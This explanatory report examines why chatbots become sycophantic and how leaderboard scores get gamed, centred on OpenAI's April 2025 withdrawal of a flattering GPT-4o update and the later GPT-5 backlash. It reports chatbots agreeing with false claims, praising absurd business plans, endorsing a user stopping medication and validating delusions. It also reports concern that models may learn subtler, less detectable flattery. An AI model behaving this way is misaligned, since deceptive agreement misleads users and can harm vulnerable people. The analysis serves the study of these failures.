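# Commercial and reputational incentives against sycophantic and gamed chatbot behaviour

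## What rewards and what punishes flattery and gamed scores

A chatbot answers people in ordinary language using a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and many smaller firms compete for users, and two kinds of misbehaviour can help them do so. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant. Benchmark gaming is raising a test score by means that do not equally improve the product people use. Flattery can attract users, and a high public ranking can bring prestige. If outsiders discover either practice, the developer can also lose trust and customers and face lawsuits.

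### What counts as sycophancy

In everyday English, a sycophant praises powerful people insincerely to gain something from them. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which develops a measure of chatbot sycophancy, identifies obsequiousness, insincerity, deference to authority and self-gain as recurring ideas in dictionary definitions. Self-gain fits a chatbot badly, because any profit from its flattery goes to the company. Researchers mostly define sycophancy by the answers a model gives, and they have found that the term covers several different behaviours.

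Flattery in tone, such as calling an ordinary question brilliant, is the easiest kind of sycophancy to notice, and it is distinct from agreeing with false claims. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5. A model that repeats this answer is showing sycophantic agreement, and if it also compliments the user, it is showing sycophantic praise too. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) makes the same distinction, defining agreement by whether the model adopts the user's position and praise by how highly it rates the position or the person. The two behaviours are separable inside the models, so a developer who trains away the compliments cannot assume that the false agreement has gone too.

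Validation of bad decisions is harder to identify, because often there is no factual claim to check. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, call it social sycophancy, which means that the model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. Their example is a user who writes that they think they did something wrong. If the model replies that the user's actions make sense, it contradicts what the user wrote but tells them what they were hoping to hear.

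A chatbot can be friendly without being sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) does not count warmth, politeness, empathy or genuine agreement as sycophancy unless the answer also sacrifices independent judgment or a correction that the user needed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) use a similar test, which they call inappropriate agreement, in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. Their automated grader first classifies the user's claim as valid, refuted, unsupported, contested and so on, then checks whether the model went along with it. A model that agrees with a correct claim passes. This takes more work than counting how often a model agrees, but such a count would penalise a chatbot for agreeing with correct claims, such as that Paris is in France.

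### How training on human ratings can produce it

A developer can build a flattering chatbot without intending to. After a language model has learned from text, developers commonly tune it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) outlines. Crowd-workers see two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, the preference model, which scores answers. The developer then adjusts the chatbot over many rounds to produce answers with higher scores.

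This training is vulnerable because the score measures what raters preferred, which depends only partly on truth. If raters favour answers that agree with them, the preference model will learn that bias and the tuning will reward it. Data on what users like can enter training in the same way. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the rewards behind the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025).

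Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, first showed that sycophancy was widespread by testing five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Meta's LLaMA 2. The assistants also gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument if the user claimed to have written it.

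To test whether human ratings were causing sycophancy, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data and had GPT-4 describe each pair in terms of 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They then fitted a statistical model to predict from those features which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6%, and the raters also rewarded truthfulness.

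A further experiment compared three responses to each of 266 common misconceptions: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the mistake. The preference model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time, probably largely because the correction was so bare. When the correction included an explanation, the sycophantic answer usually lost, and it came close to parity (45%) only on the hardest misconceptions. Crowd-workers also tended to choose the truthful answer, but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

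The sycophantic answers were unusually good, because the researchers picked each one from 4,096 attempts, so the experiment may overstate the appeal of typical sycophantic answers. It may also understate their appeal, because the crowd-workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves. The experiment therefore measured how easily bystanders believe a plausible falsehood rather than how much people enjoy hearing that they are right, which could well have a stronger effect.

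More optimisation did not always increase sycophancy, either. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three forms of sycophancy they tracked declined. Some forms rose during reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. On this evidence, human ratings contribute to sycophancy, and earlier training probably does too.

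The newest check, by Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta, finds an even smaller effect and shows where it is concentrated. They graded answers from three collections of human choices and measured how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the pair, minus how often it was the less agreeable. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection from annotators in five countries. Much of it came from cases where the user was right and agreement was proper. But where the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in the Chatbot Arena votes, against 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena voters do seem to reward flattery a good deal on moral and interpersonal questions, but the broader claim that people in general reward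 it and models learn it from them looks too strong.

Besides ratings, information about the user can also make a chatbot more sycophantic. In the same study, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. A company that adds a memory feature for convenience could therefore make its chatbot more sycophantic without changing its training.

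### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores

Chatbot Arena matters here because it makes users' preferences public and ranks companies by them. The research group LMSYS opened it in spring 2023, and the team behind it later became a company, LMArena, now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models chosen by the site. The visitor can then press one of four buttons (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad), and the models' names appear only afterwards, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). From the start, the organisers counted only votes cast while the names were hidden, according to the launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023). Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chatbot Arena* that the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people by January 2024, and they describe it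 as one of the most cited leaderboards in the field.

The scores began as Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. Elo adjusts a player's rating after each game and gives recent games more weight, which makes sense for people, who improve and decline. Most language models stay the same once released. In December 2023 the site therefore moved to the Bradley–Terry model, which takes the whole history of votes at once and finds the set of scores that makes those votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, as LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains. The reading of the scores did not change. The difference between two Arena scores predicts how often one model will beat the other:

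P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score B − score A)/400))

Suppose model A has 1200 points and model B has 1100. The exponent is (1100 − 1200)/400, or −0.25. Ten to the power of −0.25 is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is about 0.64, so with a 100-point lead A should take about 64% of the votes between the two. *GenAI Arena* (2024) gives the same result for these scores. Equal scores give 50%. A 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one, as *Elo Uncovered* (2023) notes, or roughly 91%.

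The leads that companies boast about are far smaller. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) points to public discussion of differences of 5 to 20 points, and by the formula, a model with a 20-point lead would win about 53% of votes. Arena now shows a range of possible ranks beside each model's place because neighbouring models are often effectively tied, given the uncertainty in their scores, but a press release can still quote the single number. A developer near the top needs only a few more votes in every hundred to move up, and a slightly more appealing manner could win them.

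A chatbot's manner probably affects how people vote. A voter sees two texts, often on a subject they cannot check, and picks the one they like. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) found that length and formatting strongly affected the rankings, and that controlling for them changed the order. LMArena later extended the analysis to emojis and tone, using a Google model to label each chatbot's side of a conversation from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which is what the rating formula predicts for a 100-point lead. When LMArena controlled for tone and emojis, xAI's Grok-3 and the special version of Llama 4 that Meta had entered on the site fell in rank, while Anthropic's plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

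The analysis is observational, as LMArena concedes, and cheerful answers may also be better in other ways. Oddly, very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. Voters seem to like most kinds of expressiveness, not just flattery.

A thumbs-up in a chatbot app has the same weakness as an Arena vote. The user gives it while reading, before acting on the advice, and nothing later records whether the advice led to a failed business or a lost friend. Tuning a chatbot to please a company's own raters is much the same as tuning it to climb Arena. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the paper behind the Anthropic data, treats preference-model scores, Elo scores and win rates as interchangeable, and converts a one-point difference on its preference model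 into about 174 Elo points.

### When a high score is a gamed score

Pleasing readers is part of a chatbot's purpose, so climbing the leaderboard is not in itself cheating. Clearer formatting, for example, helps everyone. Climbing becomes a problem when the score rises without a matching improvement in the product. Bansal and Maini give the example of developers who fine-tune models on Arena's published conversations. The model gets better at the kinds of prompts Arena's visitors like to send, so its rank overstates how well it will do elsewhere.

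Tests with fixed questions have a related problem called contamination, where test questions or answers end up in a model's training data. This can happen by accident. Much of MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, comes from practice tests on the internet, and developers train models on text from the internet. Several studies have also reported a sign of contamination in which models score well on a set of school mathematics problems but markedly worse when researchers alter the problems slightly. Outsiders who see only the final score can't tell whether contamination was accidental or deliberate, which helps developers who do it deliberately.

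A high score brings money as well as pride. Bansal and Maini observe that evaluations shape the opinions of clients and investors, who seldom have the means to run their own tests.

### Weighing the gain against exposure

The risk of exposure deters a developer from flattery or gaming scores only if the loss it would suffer if the public found out, multiplied by the chance of that happening, is greater than the gain.

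Even a loss three times the size of the gain does not deter a developer who weighs only gains against losses if detection is unlikely enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the gain is 10 units and the loss if detected is 30. If the chance of detection is 0.2, the expected loss is 6 and the developer goes ahead. If the chance is 0.5, the expected loss is 15 and the developer holds back. Detection deters the developer only when its chance exceeds one in three. If exposure also wipes out the gain, that threshold drops to one in four, which is still above 0.2.

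The comparison assumes that someone at the company makes it. A model can become sycophantic through its ratings without anyone there choosing that, in which case there is no decision for a threat to deter. The threat can still give the company a reason to test for flattery before release.

The first factor that affects p is whether users can see the behaviour. Almost anyone can spot gushing praise, but only someone who knows the truth can spot agreement with a false claim, and the user who made the claim is the least likely to know it. Validation of a bad decision may go unnoticed by everyone because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, personal questions have no reference answers and a single reply is hard to judge. Users tend to be pleased with this validation, so few complain. Ordinary users also have nothing to compare a gamed score with, although a researcher who can run the released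 model may notice that it falls short.

For the behaviour to be punished, someone must also trace it to something the developer did. Sycophancy can come from early training, from raters, from a memory feature or from the way the user phrased the question, and the company holds the records that would show which. Three months after OpenAI withdrew its update, Georgetown Law still listed as open questions who had approved it and how it had performed on internal tests. Leaderboard gaming is easier to trace, because somebody has to submit a particular version of a model under a particular label. If users notice a problem half the time and someone traces it in half of those cases (invented figures again), p is 0.25, which is back below the turning point of one in three for the gain and loss above.

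The size of L depends heavily on whether customers can switch. A casual user can open a rival's chatbot in a minute. Switching is harder for someone with years of saved conversations, or for an employee whose firm has signed a contract. Users who like the flattery have no wish to leave, and the company can even lose them by making the model less agreeable.

Screenshots raise both p and L. Any reader can understand a picture of ChatGPT applauding a plan to sell excrement on a stick, one of the examples users shared in April 2025, and a newspaper can print it beside the company's name. A preference that shifts a few votes in a hundred, or a habit of siding with the user in quarrels, shows up only across thousands of conversations and is hard to convey in a picture. Georgetown Law reports a worry among AI experts that later models will flatter more skilfully and be harder to catch. The difference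 in visibility gives some support to that worry, because a company that fears only screenshots has reason to remove the gushing but much less reason to look for subtler problems.

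## OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days after finishing the release, the company began withdrawing it because it flattered people too much. OpenAI published two explanations within a week, and in November 2025 the New York Times published a long account based on interviews with staff. OpenAI's statements give the dates, the technical cause and the reason for launching. Several of the more awkward details, including the claim that the flattering version brought people back more often, come from employees the newspaper did not name.

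OpenAI had plenty to gain from a model that people enjoyed. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the company's two explanations, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot, and that some colleagues asked why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

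OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the measure to the same reporters, arguing that if people return to ChatGPT, it must be useful enough to come back to. That is often true, but a return rate doesn't distinguish people who come back for help with a spreadsheet from those who come back for praise.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI released an earlier GPT-4o update, which employees called GG, on 27 March 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described it as more intuitive and collaborative, with slightly more concise answers and fewer emojis. The software developer Willison (2025) noted in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* that it went straight to second place on Chatbot Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5. But in *ChatGPT’s Flattery Problem*, Crouse (2025) was reporting complaints by 22 April that the update had made the chatbot fawn over people.

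OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update, which employees called HH, on 24 April and finished the next day. In its release notes, the company promised better use of saved memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that would make the model more proactive in conversation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

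Altman conceded a problem almost at once. When a user complained that ChatGPT had been "very yes-man-like lately", he replied that it "glazes too much" (slang for praising lavishly) and that he would fix it, according to NDTV. The first version of The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) had reported the admission by Saturday 26 April.

Over the weekend, users filled X and Reddit with screenshots. The best known showed ChatGPT praising the plan to sell excrement on a stick and, according to VentureBeat (2025), suggesting a $30,000 investment in it. When another user mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT said the idea had potential. A third user claimed to have saved a toaster at the expense of three cows and two cats, and ChatGPT appeared to reassure them, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after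 chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025). In one of the more serious examples, ChatGPT appeared to tell a user that it was proud of them for coming off their medication.

Some of these users were testing the chatbot with statements they didn't believe, so the screenshots are poor evidence of how often ordinary users got such answers. But they show how the model could respond to someone who meant what they said.

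OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days after the release and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That day Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", and promised fixes within the week. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. On Monday Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, called this a first fix. He wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had since found an antidote, according to VentureBeat (2025).

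OpenAI was soon dissatisfied with the fix. On the same Monday, 28 April, the teams behind ChatGPT gathered in an improvised war room in San Francisco, and the company began replacing HH with GG. The change took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. Free users had the old version back by Tuesday 29 April, and Altman hoped to restore it for paying users later that day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

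OpenAI published a short first explanation on the Tuesday, blaming too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called it "relatively thin" and said several journalists had already contacted him. Three days later the company published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), in which it described how it trains and reviews its models and admitted launching the update despite doubts among its own testers.

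### How the training went wrong

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, each meant to change its personality and helpfulness. To make an update, the company first trains the underlying model on ideal answers written by people or existing models, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which could include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight of each signal matters as much as the choice of signals, because a model will learn to trade a small loss on one signal for a large gain on another if that raises the total score.

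The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback and memory and to add fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made this worse, since users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer.

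An example with invented numbers shows how separate tests can miss such a problem. Suppose the combined reward is 3 points higher for a frank answer than for a flattering one, and three planned changes each shift the difference by 1.2 points towards flattery. With any one change, the frank answer still scores 1.8 points higher, so engineers who test that change alone see nothing wrong. With all three, the flattering answer scores 0.6 points higher, and reinforcement learning starts to push the model towards flattery.

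OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It gave no weights for the signals and did not estimate how much each change contributed. It had seen saved memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that they did so broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account, in which teams examined HH and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. In both accounts, user signals were a large part of the problem, but OpenAI's published analysis does not establish that they were the only cause.

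It is also unclear how new this use of feedback was. OpenAI first described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models, but in its second explanation it described a reward based on that data as an addition in the April update. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that the company seemed not to have used the ratings this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. Perhaps OpenAI had used them elsewhere in training.

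OpenAI had been choosing models by user preference for some time. In August 2024 it justified a GPT-4o update by saying that ChatGPT users tended to prefer it, but admitted in the same release note that it could not say exactly how the answers differed. A company that chooses models this way can release a more flattering one without knowing that users prefer it because it flatters them.

McLaughlin's remark about the system message suggests another possible cause. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published what he claimed were the instructions from before and after the rollback. The earlier instructions were to adapt to the user's tone and match their "vibe", while the later ones were to be direct and avoid sycophantic flattery. If the texts are genuine, the earlier instructions made the flattery worse,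 but they can hardly have been the main cause, because OpenAI changed them on Sunday night and still withdrew the model on Monday. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued that training a model to flatter changes its weights, the numbers that determine its answers, so new instructions can't simply turn the flattery off. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, similarly wrote on Reddit that system prompts were too blunt a tool for teaching a model to disagree gracefully.

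### Why the checks did not stop it

OpenAI checked each new model in several ways before release. Staff ran it on fixed sets of test questions ("offline evaluations"), and internal experts talked to it at length to judge how it felt (a "vibe check"). Separate safety evaluations could block a launch. Finally, the company ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version while others kept the old one.

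The offline evaluations, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. But none of the tests OpenAI used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. The company had researchers working on related problems, such as mirroring the user and emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

This gap was odd because OpenAI already knew about the problem. Its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, included an instruction not to be sycophantic. The company acknowledged that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI also would not have had to invent a test from scratch. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and Georgetown Law points to two public collections of test material.

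The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a weapon. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about suicide and health. A chatbot that tells a sincere user that their bad plan is brilliant would pass most of these tests, because the user has no malicious purpose and the answer may contain no forbidden information.

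Georgetown Law connects the failure with wider cuts to safety work at OpenAI, citing a Financial Times report from earlier in April that the company had sharply reduced the time and resources for safety testing. The cuts may have contributed to a culture of quick launches, but they do not explain this failure very well, since more time on the same tests would still have left sycophancy unmeasured.

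The A/B test gave the most encouraging results. OpenAI compares versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, by choices between two answers side by side, and by patterns of use. The company confirmed that the people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers had made many candidates, narrowed them to a handful by scores for intelligence and safety, and tried those on users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of one candidate, HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Neither OpenAI nor the reporters said how large the increase was.

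This evidence was not independent of the training. OpenAI had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings and then used ratings of the same kind to judge whether the model was better. The model could therefore be expected to score well whether it was giving people better help or more flattery. Side-by-side choices and return visits add some information, but a pleasant falsehood can also lead people to prefer a response or come back.

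The A/B test may still have been right about what people liked, despite the public reaction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's most vocal users hated HH, but vocal users are a small part of the 500 million. Jang acknowledged that some people had enjoyed the outgoing, emoji-rich personality and found it useful for brainstorming. An average can favour a version that many users modestly prefer even if a few, who may be the ones posting screenshots, strongly dislike it.

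Users can also tire of flattery. An observer quoted by Fortune on 29 April thought that flattering answers probably win side-by-side comparisons but annoy people when the flattery is everywhere. When Goldman used ChatGPT for her own work, it called her material "a game-changer" and praised her instincts. This felt good until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate.

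OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off. It also wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, because some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Unnamed employees remember a clearer warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the New York Times that the team had judged HH to be off. According to the reporters, the complaint was that the model was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in extravagant language. Three employees said that the team had set up a channel on Slack, the workplace messaging service, to discuss the sycophancy.

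These accounts are hard to reconcile completely. OpenAI may mean that nobody recorded sycophancy as a finding in the formal tests, which could be true even if there was a lively discussion on Slack. But if the employees are right about the timing and subject of the channel, OpenAI's published version makes the warning sound vaguer than it was. The Slack messages would probably settle the matter, but they aren't public.

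The update had good test results, but some of OpenAI's expert testers disliked it. OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests override the testers' "vibe checks". People in favour of launching could point to a measured gain in users' approval, while the testers had no measurements to support their impression. None of the tests measured the harm that public embarrassment might do to the company.

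### What OpenAI promised and what it did afterwards

OpenAI's main promise in May 2025 was to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch. It named hallucination (confidently stating false things), deception, unreliability and personality, and said it would act on proxy measurements or expert judgment even when A/B test results were good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. In some cases it planned to add an "alpha" phase, in which users who opted in could try a model and give direct feedback before launch. It also promised to announce later updates, including subtle ones, and explain their known limitations.

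When Georgetown Law reviewed OpenAI's promises at the end of July 2025, the company had published only general summaries of its fixes, with no technical details, and had not arranged for anyone independent to check them, so outsiders could verify little. More evidence has appeared since.

The promise about blocking launches is the hardest to assess, because the public may never learn of a model that a company holds back. In one favourable early sign, OpenAI announced on 6 June 2025 that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini, a smaller model, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. This time the company acted on its own measurements, apparently without waiting for ridicule. However, it acted only after release, and the problem was an increase in content flags rather than an over-friendly personality.

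A launch in August 2026 raises more doubt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for ChatGPT's new default models, reports tests in which simulated users hold long, deliberately difficult conversations with the model. On self-harm, the share of the model's messages that complied with policy fell from 96.7% for the previous default to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the version for Plus and Pro subscribers, so the share that broke policy tripled. OpenAI acknowledged that the decline was statistically significant but launched the model, saying that tests with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses. It promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

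The comparison with April 2025 is imperfect. OpenAI built these conversations to be hard, so the failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Its tests with real users measured bad answers rather than what people liked, which is a considerable improvement on counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Still, in both cases OpenAI launched despite a warning from an internal test or judgment, because results from live users looked better. In May 2025, OpenAI promised to stop treating good online results as enough to settle such a disagreement.

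OpenAI did build tests for sycophancy. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a third-party collection of benchmark results, lists a much lower score for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o. But the safety results in the August 2026 document do not include a sycophancy test, and neither do those in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026), which covers an earlier model in the same line. Both include tests of emotional reliance and mental health, which only partly overlap with sycophancy. For example, a model can endorse a user's bad investment without encouraging emotional dependence. OpenAI may still run sycophancy tests privately, but readers cannot tell from these two documents whether the newer models flatter more or less than the old ones.

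OpenAI has partly kept its promise to communicate better. Its release notes now announce small changes in tone and in how long a model thinks before answering. In February 2026 the company admitted in them that it had accidentally reduced one of its thinking-time settings. The June 2025 entries for a voice update and a new reasoning model also included sections on limitations, as promised. But the entries for changes to ChatGPT's tone between January and May 2026 list only improvements, although a change in tone was what had gone wrong in April 2025.

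One of those entries suggests that phrasing which encourages people to keep chatting can still reach the public. On 16 March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce what it called teaser-style phrasing, such as "You'll never believe…", which online publishers also use to get people to click on the next page. OpenAI did not explain in the notes how the model came to use such phrasing. Here too, it corrected the problem only after release.

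OpenAI also suggested in April 2025 that a single default personality could not suit everyone, and ChatGPT users can now choose among several and adjust the warmth and the number of emojis. In September 2025 the company revised its Model Spec partly in response to public input, a partial step towards the "democratic feedback" it had said it was exploring. An October 2025 revision discouraged language that could make users emotionally reliant on the model, and one in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false premises. These revisions make the company's stated standard clearer, but they don't show how well the models meet it.

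In its first explanation, OpenAI made a promise that may matter more than any of these, to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it collects and applies feedback. The effect of that promise depends largely on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. If it measures whether people keep returning, HH would have scored well, at least on the four employees' account of its daily return rate. Asking people some weeks later whether the advice had been any good would be a better measure, but OpenAI has not specified one in its published accounts of the episode.

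### What the outcry removed

OpenAI withdrew the update quickly, in large part because its behaviour was so ridiculous. The company finished releasing it on a Friday and was withdrawing it by Monday. OpenAI credits its own monitoring as well as user feedback, but its tests and metrics had looked good before the launch, and it had released the update despite testers' doubts. The obvious new information over the weekend was public complaints. These were easy to make, because anyone could type in a silly business plan and post the reply, and they reached the chief executive directly.

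Yet the rollback returned users to GG, an earlier version that still had the problem, though OpenAI described it as having "more balanced behavior". Two days earlier Altman had blamed the last couple of updates, and the release notes show only two in the preceding two months, HH and GG. The March complaints reported by Crouse also concerned GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries likewise conclude that GG was one of the versions Altman had called too sycophantic. They report that OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding by returning to an older version.

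GG shows that a company can keep a flattering model in use when the flattery is a little less absurd. It had been the default for four weeks before HH arrived, and OpenAI had not withdrawn it despite complaints. In March, Altman and other leaders had also received many puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the emails put the behaviour "on our radar", but they did not lead to a rollback. Later lawsuits alleged that some of the users in such conversations had been in serious trouble.

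Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argued that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad" at sycophancy. He expected later systems to flatter more skilfully. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that training might cause this by accident. A company that tries to teach a model not to flatter may only teach it to avoid flattery that people will notice. If raters penalise only the gushing answers they recognise, training does not discourage subtler forms of agreement. Neither man had evidence that OpenAI's fixes had done this, but the return to GG makes their concern more plausible, because users and the company both treated a less obvious version of the same fault as acceptable.

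The episode seems to have done OpenAI little commercial harm. The company faced several days of mockery, its engineers spent at least a day undoing the release, and VentureBeat advised businesses to demand more control over their chatbots' personalities or consider models they could run themselves. But there is no sign of a lasting loss of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put ChatGPT's weekly audience at 800 million in November 2025, 60% more than OpenAI had reported in April, though it might have grown faster without the episode.

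The pressure to please users also remained. The Decoder reported the view that reversing one update doesn't change a company's need to keep subscribers, so its models will still tend to avoid telling people what they don't want to hear. The release notes list only one further change to GPT-4o after the rollback, to image generation on 12 May, although OpenAI may have made smaller, unlisted adjustments. GPT-4o stayed the default until August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating. By October, Turley was warning staff in a "Code Orange" message that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users.

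## The complaints when GPT-4o was replaced

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, the default since May 2024. GPT-5 validated people less and challenged delusional thinking. Users had complained of too much flattery in April, but now they found the new model cold and asked for GPT-4o back. OpenAI agreed the next day.

### A reversal within a day

OpenAI gave ChatGPT users no transition period, as Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. Once an account received GPT-5, it lost access to the older models, and existing conversations opened in GPT-5. Software developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, which connects other programs to OpenAI's models. GPT-5 was partly meant to remove the menu of models, which had left many people on GPT-4o simply because it was the default. ChatGPT would now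 pick a suitable model for each question.

The automatic switching broke down for part of the first day. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman admitted on 8 August that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Some of the earliest complaints may therefore have been about a fault, and others had little to do with personality. Users also objected to slow responses, short answers and tighter message limits, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it 'warmer and less annoying'* (2025), and some suspected that OpenAI was cutting costs.

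Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* distinguished people who had lost a way of working from people who felt a personal loss. One Reddit user in the second group wrote, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and that its warmth had felt human. Notebookcheck reported that some users vowed to cancel their subscriptions, but there is no public count of how many did.

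On 8 August Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and said OpenAI would watch usage when deciding how long to keep it. By 12 August all paying users could select it, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before removing it again. Free users had to stay with GPT-5. The concession was easy because OpenAI was still running GPT-4o for developers and could offer it as an option while keeping GPT-5 as the default.

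Altman wrote that OpenAI had "underestimated" how much people cared about certain qualities of GPT-4o, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways, according to NE Herald's *Sam Altman addresses GPT-5 backlash* (2025). He also said that suddenly removing a model people depended on for their work was a mistake.

OpenAI then changed GPT-5 itself. In mid-August, Altman promised a warmer version, and later that month he told reporters that the company had updated the tone. "I like the new one much better," he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Fast-Tracks GPT-6 After Rocky GPT-5 Rollout*. He added that OpenAI was working with psychologists and measuring how users felt, but it had not published that research.

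Subscribers who went back to GPT-4o sometimes got answers from a different model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that Turley confirmed on 27 September that ChatGPT could switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. In October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, the faster version of GPT-5, to handle those parts of conversations, according to Mint's *OpenAI routes sensitive conversations to GPT-5 Instant to offer more thoughtful responses*.

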